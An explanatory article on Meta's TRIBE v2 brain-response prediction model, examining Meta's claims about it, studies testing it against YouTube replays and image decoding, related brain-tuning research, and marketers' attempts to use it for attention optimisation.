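AI developers might learn something from brain data even if AI models and brains compute in different ways. Meta presents TRIBE v2 partly as a way to build better AI. Separately, it promises its users an AI agent that understands them, but it does not appear to have said that it predicts brain responses in order to build AI that understands people.

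### What Meta says TRIBE v2 is for

In its announcement, Meta mostly discusses brain research and neurological disorders. It adds that breakthroughs in neuroscience could improve AI systems "by directly guiding their development from neuroscientific principles", but it doesn't name any such principle or any AI system that would benefit. In the discussion of their paper, d'Ascoli and colleagues propose ways for neuroscientists to use the model, such as trying out an experiment on it before running the experiment in a scanner, but they don't propose any uses for AI developers.

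Jean-Rémi King, who co-wrote both the TRIBE v2 paper and the 2022 study of Dutch readers, said in IBM Think's *The brain in the machine* that he is most excited about medicine, where he hopes for earlier diagnosis and better-matched treatment. On AI, he pointed to the brain's efficiency, saying that people learn to speak from a few million words with an organ that weighs 1.3 kilograms and runs on 20 watts. The Pythia language models described earlier trained on about 300 billion tokens. That is about 3,000 times as many as the words a child hears, even assuming 100 million words, a higher estimate than King's.

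TRIBE v2 is not an obvious tool for closing this gap. It predicts how adults' brains respond to a film, not how a child learns from one, and d'Ascoli and colleagues list brain development among the things they hope to add. Its three encoders also learned from huge amounts of data, as AI models usually do.

The language about understanding people comes from Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. In his July 2025 letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, he described AI that "knows us deeply". In *The Future is for Everyone*, from August 2026, he promised everyone a personal agent that "understands you, your goals, and everything you care about". He says the agent would draw on a person's private content and on devices such as glasses that pick up what the wearer sees and hears. Neither text mentions TRIBE v2 or brain research.

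### From an average response to a person's goals

"Understanding people" can refer to several abilities, some much harder than others. Suppose a woman watches a cooking video because her father, who has diabetes, is coming to dinner.

| Ability | In the example | Can TRIBE v2 do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the average response | How viewers' brains typically respond to the video | Partly |
| Predict one person's response | How her brain responds | Partly, after fine-tuning on her scans |
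| Infer beliefs and goals | She wants a dessert that her father can eat | No |
| Act well on them | Suggest a suitable recipe without telling the other guests about his illness | No |

The model that Meta released has only the first ability. Its input is the video, so it makes the same prediction for this woman as for a bored viewer waiting for a bus. A more accurate readout could not tell the two apart, because the input contains no information about the viewer. Fine-tuning adds information about a particular person, but it requires her to spend time in a scanner. It also captures how her brain tends to respond but not why she chose this video today.

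d'Ascoli and colleagues call it a "more fundamental limitation" that their model treats the brain as a passive observer and does not model behaviour. That matters here because people reveal their goals largely through what they do. The woman might skip the part about icing, pause to write down an ingredient, or search for a sugar substitute. TRIBE v2 takes none of these actions as input and predicts none of them. It also receives only pictures, sound and language, and it models healthy adults, so it has no access to hunger, touch or illness.

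The same applies to the simulated pain experiment, because predicting that readers will think about a character's feelings is different from working out what the character feels. The words "my father has diabetes" give a chatbot better evidence about the woman's goal than any predicted brain map could.

Acting well toward a person also requires more than understanding them. In his August essay, Zuckerberg defines alignment as ensuring that agents share a person's goals and values, not Meta's. An agent could understand a person without sharing their goals and values, just as a salesman who knows what a customer fears can use that knowledge to help the customer or to exploit him.

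### Predicted responses and YouTube replays

A prediction of the average brain response could still be useful if it indicated what large numbers of people will do. Researchers have found links between real brain scans and the behavior of large groups. In 2012 Gregory Berns and Sara Moore reported that activity in reward-related areas while people listened to songs predicted which songs later became popular. In 2017 Alexander Genevsky and colleagues found a similar link for crowdfunding projects.

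In *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay*, Sahu and Pandey (2026) tested whether predicted responses work too. For many popular videos, YouTube publishes a curve showing which moments viewers replay most. Sahu and Pandey ran the first minute of 48 such videos, including music, comedy, talks and science, through TRIBE. They describe the model as the winner of the Algonauts competition, but the download they name is TRIBE v2.

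They reduced the predicted brain maps to one number per second by squaring the response at all 20,484 points, averaging the squares and taking the square root. With only two points, at 0.3 and −0.4, the result would be √[(0.09 + 0.16)/2], or about 0.35. The number is high when the predicted responses are strong, whether positive or negative. They then compared this number over time with the replay curve.

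Viewers often replay the opening of a video, and the predicted response often declines over a clip, so the two curves could correlate regardless of the video's content. To prevent this, Sahu and Pandey subtracted a smooth trend over time from each curve and correlated the remainders. The average correlation was 0.058, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.15. This was not significantly different from the 0.040 for loudness alone.

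The interval is wide because the correlation varied a lot between videos. Its standard deviation was 0.33, so the standard error of the average over 48 videos is 0.33/√48, or about 0.05. The study therefore makes it unlikely that the average correlation is above about 0.14, which would explain 2% of the variance, but it cannot exclude one below 0.1. Noise in the replay curves does not explain the result, since Sahu and Pandey estimate that a perfect predictor would have reached a correlation of about 0.9.

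Restricting the summary to particular brain networks did not help. Neither did using the average response in three areas linked to value and attention.

A trained readout scored much higher as an attention predictor, but it had learned the typical shape of a replay curve. Sahu and Pandey fitted a linear model to predict the replay curve from the brain maps, and it reached a correlation of 0.47 on videos it had not seen. A control that ignored the brain maps and always guessed the average curve of the training videos also reached 0.47. With a more flexible correction for time, the readout's score fell to 0.14, and its predictions matched the curves of unrelated videos just as well (0.15).

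Sahu and Pandey also tried measuring how similarly different people's brains respond at each moment, which Jacek Dmochowski and colleagues had linked to audience preferences in 2014. The released TRIBE v2 cannot provide this measure because it gives the same predictions for everyone, so they trained simpler encoding models on scans of four people and measured how well the four predictions agreed. This agreement did not track replays either (−0.04).

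Their explanation is that a model trained to predict a group response loses the variation that behaviour depends on. This is only partly convincing, because a replay curve is a total over many viewers, so differences between individuals should matter less. The released model's lack of reward areas seems at least as important. It covers only the surface of the brain, and the nucleus accumbens, which was central to the earlier studies of songs and crowdfunding, lies deep inside. People also replay moments for reasons that have little to do with their first response, such as missing a line or wanting to copy a step in a recipe.

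The result does not extend to every kind of audience behaviour. Sahu and Pandey found no significant link between predicted responses and a video's views or likes, but every video had at least 80,000 views, so the sample included no real failures. In Rodrigues's memorability test, the predicted brain maps were informative but had no consistent advantage over video embeddings.

### Artificial scans for reconstructing images

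TRIBE v2 has been more useful for decoding real brain scans. *Boosting Brain-to-Image Decoding with TRIBE v2 Data Augmentation* tested the model's predicted brain responses as extra training data for both retrieving and reconstructing photographs. For reconstruction, it used DynaDiff, a generative model that produces a picture of what a person was looking at.

The Meta researchers trained DynaDiff separately for four people, using each person's responses to about 9,000 photographs. They then added an equal number of artificial responses to photographs that the person had never seen. The average correlation between the pixels of the original photographs and their reconstructions rose from 0.055 to 0.145. Seven of the eight quality measures improved for all four people. Adding twice as many artificial responses as real ones improved the results less.

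In the retrieval tests, artificial responses could replace some scanning time. On one dataset, a linear decoder matched its usual performance with about 4 hours of real scans per person instead of 13.3, and on the other with about 7 hours instead of 10. A more powerful decoder still needed about 90% of the real data.

These gains suggest that TRIBE v2 has learned something about the average visual response that also applies to new people and still photographs. They could help laboratories that cannot afford long scanning sessions. But the decoder still needs hours of scans from each person, and it recovers the photograph the person is looking at, not what they think of it.

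### Training AI models on human data

Research on "brain-tuning", which does not use TRIBE v2, provides better evidence for Meta's idea that neuroscience could improve AI. In brain-tuning, researchers use brain scans to change the AI model instead of keeping it frozen.

Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024), in *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning*, applied the method to three speech models with about 90 million weights each. The brain scans, which TRIBE v2 also trained on, came from eight people who listened to 6.4 hours of stories. They added a linear layer to each model to predict the scans from the model's output, then adjusted both the layer and most of the model to reduce the prediction error. They then tested the adjusted models on tasks without brain data, such as recognising speech, identifying words and recognising emotion.

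Any additional training might improve the models somewhat, so the team ran several controls. One used scans that no longer matched the audio, and another used a larger speech model's embeddings instead of scans. The brain-tuned models outperformed both controls and the original models. They also predicted new scans in the brain's language areas better, while relying less on basic properties of the sound.

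The gains were largest on two tasks: identifying the speech sounds in a recording and classifying sentences by phonetic type. These do not sound like tests of meaning, but Moussa and colleagues treat them that way because speech models also improved on them when trained to match the embeddings of GPT-2 or Llama 2, which contain richer information about meaning. That is reasonable evidence, but it also suggests that developers may have little reason to pay for brain scans if a text model can supply part of the same information for less money.

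*BrainWavLM* (2025) offers further evidence that a speech model learns about meaning from brain scans. It tuned another speech model on brain data, and the model's final layers came to represent more about meaning and less about sound. The tuned model also predicted brain responses in people whose scans were not used in the tuning. In *Fine-tuning language encoding models on slow fMRI improves prediction for fast ECoG* (2026), tuning on fMRI improved predictions of recordings from electrodes on the brain's surface, so the models had learned more than features specific to the blood-oxygen signal. But predicting brain responses better need not make a model better at any other task.

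Text models show a similar but less certain benefit. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Gabriele Merlin and Mariya Toneva compared models on more than 200 language datasets. A brain-tuned model did better than other fine-tuned versions in all five areas tested, from word structure to reasoning, and better than the original model mainly on meaning and grammar. The comparison with the original matters more to a developer, because fine-tuning on a few stories can itself damage a model. Merlin and Toneva mainly counted how often one model significantly beat another, which shows how widespread the gains were but not how large. Their largest model had about one billion weights, so it is unclear whether brain-tuning would help a frontier model.

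Human judgements, like brain scans, can improve AI. In 2025 Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues trained a "teacher" model to imitate people's choices of the odd one out among three pictures, then used it to adjust existing vision models. The adjusted models matched people's judgements of similarity more closely, generalised better, and performed better on images unlike those in their training.

This method directly changes the model's representational geometry. To pick the street as the odd one out among a face, a dog and a street, a model must place the face and the dog closer to each other than to the street. Brain-tuning with a linear layer only makes the brain's response easier to read out, so the distances can still be quite different. Judgements are also much cheaper to collect than scans.

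TRIBE v2 could in principle generate unlimited artificial scans for brain-tuning. However, it computes those scans from the embeddings of V-JEPA 2, Wav2Vec-BERT and Llama, so a model tuned on the scans might learn only what those three models already represent. To find out, researchers would need to compare that model with one tuned directly on the embeddings, much as Moussa and colleagues did with their larger speech model.

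Even when brain-tuning succeeds, it mostly improves a model's understanding of language, not of the person speaking. In the speech study, the task closest to understanding people is recognising emotion, but Moussa and colleagues consider it the task that depends least on meaning, because tone of voice conveys so much of the emotion.

### Optimising content for attention

If a model predicts brain responses from content, someone can also use it to search for content that produces a chosen response. Bladon and Bent did this by adjusting images to raise the predicted response of one brain area. They note that the procedure is simple to run and needs no new training data. An advertiser could apply it to a thumbnail or the opening seconds of a video.

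Marketers took an interest within days. A blog post from late March 2026, *How I turned Meta AI's brain scanner model*, describes turning TRIBE v2 into a tool for scoring web content. The post claims that human attention is "literally measurable" and that TRIBE v2 can predict it before content is published. The TRIBE v2 paper does not support this, since d'Ascoli and colleagues did not measure attention or any other behaviour.

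The YouTube result is also evidence against it. Sahu and Pandey write that a reliable predictor of engagement could be used to make manipulative media, and that their negative finding reduces this concern for the approach they tested. The concern remains because they tested whether ordinary videos with stronger predicted responses get more replays, not whether someone could hold attention by editing a video to raise a particular response. A later model that included reward areas might also do better.

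Optimisation can exploit a model's errors, as it may have done with the fine texture in Bladon and Bent's colour image for the face area. An advertisement optimised in the same way might raise TRIBE v2's predicted response without interesting viewers. Researchers could test this by editing some clips to raise the predicted response, editing others at random by a similar amount, and comparing how long people watch each kind.

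Meta released the model under a licence that forbids commercial use (CC BY-NC). This should deter large advertisers, but it is hard to enforce against private use, because a finished advertisement does not show which software helped to make it. A company could also train its own version, since Meta has published the design and the code. The licence does not bind Meta itself, which earns most of its money from advertising.

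However, Meta has much better tools for this purpose. Its platforms already record what billions of people watch, skip and share, and a system trained on those records can learn directly what holds each user's attention. A predicted average brain response would appeal more to someone without such data, such as a small advertiser choosing between two drafts that nobody has seen yet. For now, based on the replay study, that advertiser has little reason to prefer TRIBE v2 to a measurement of loudness.
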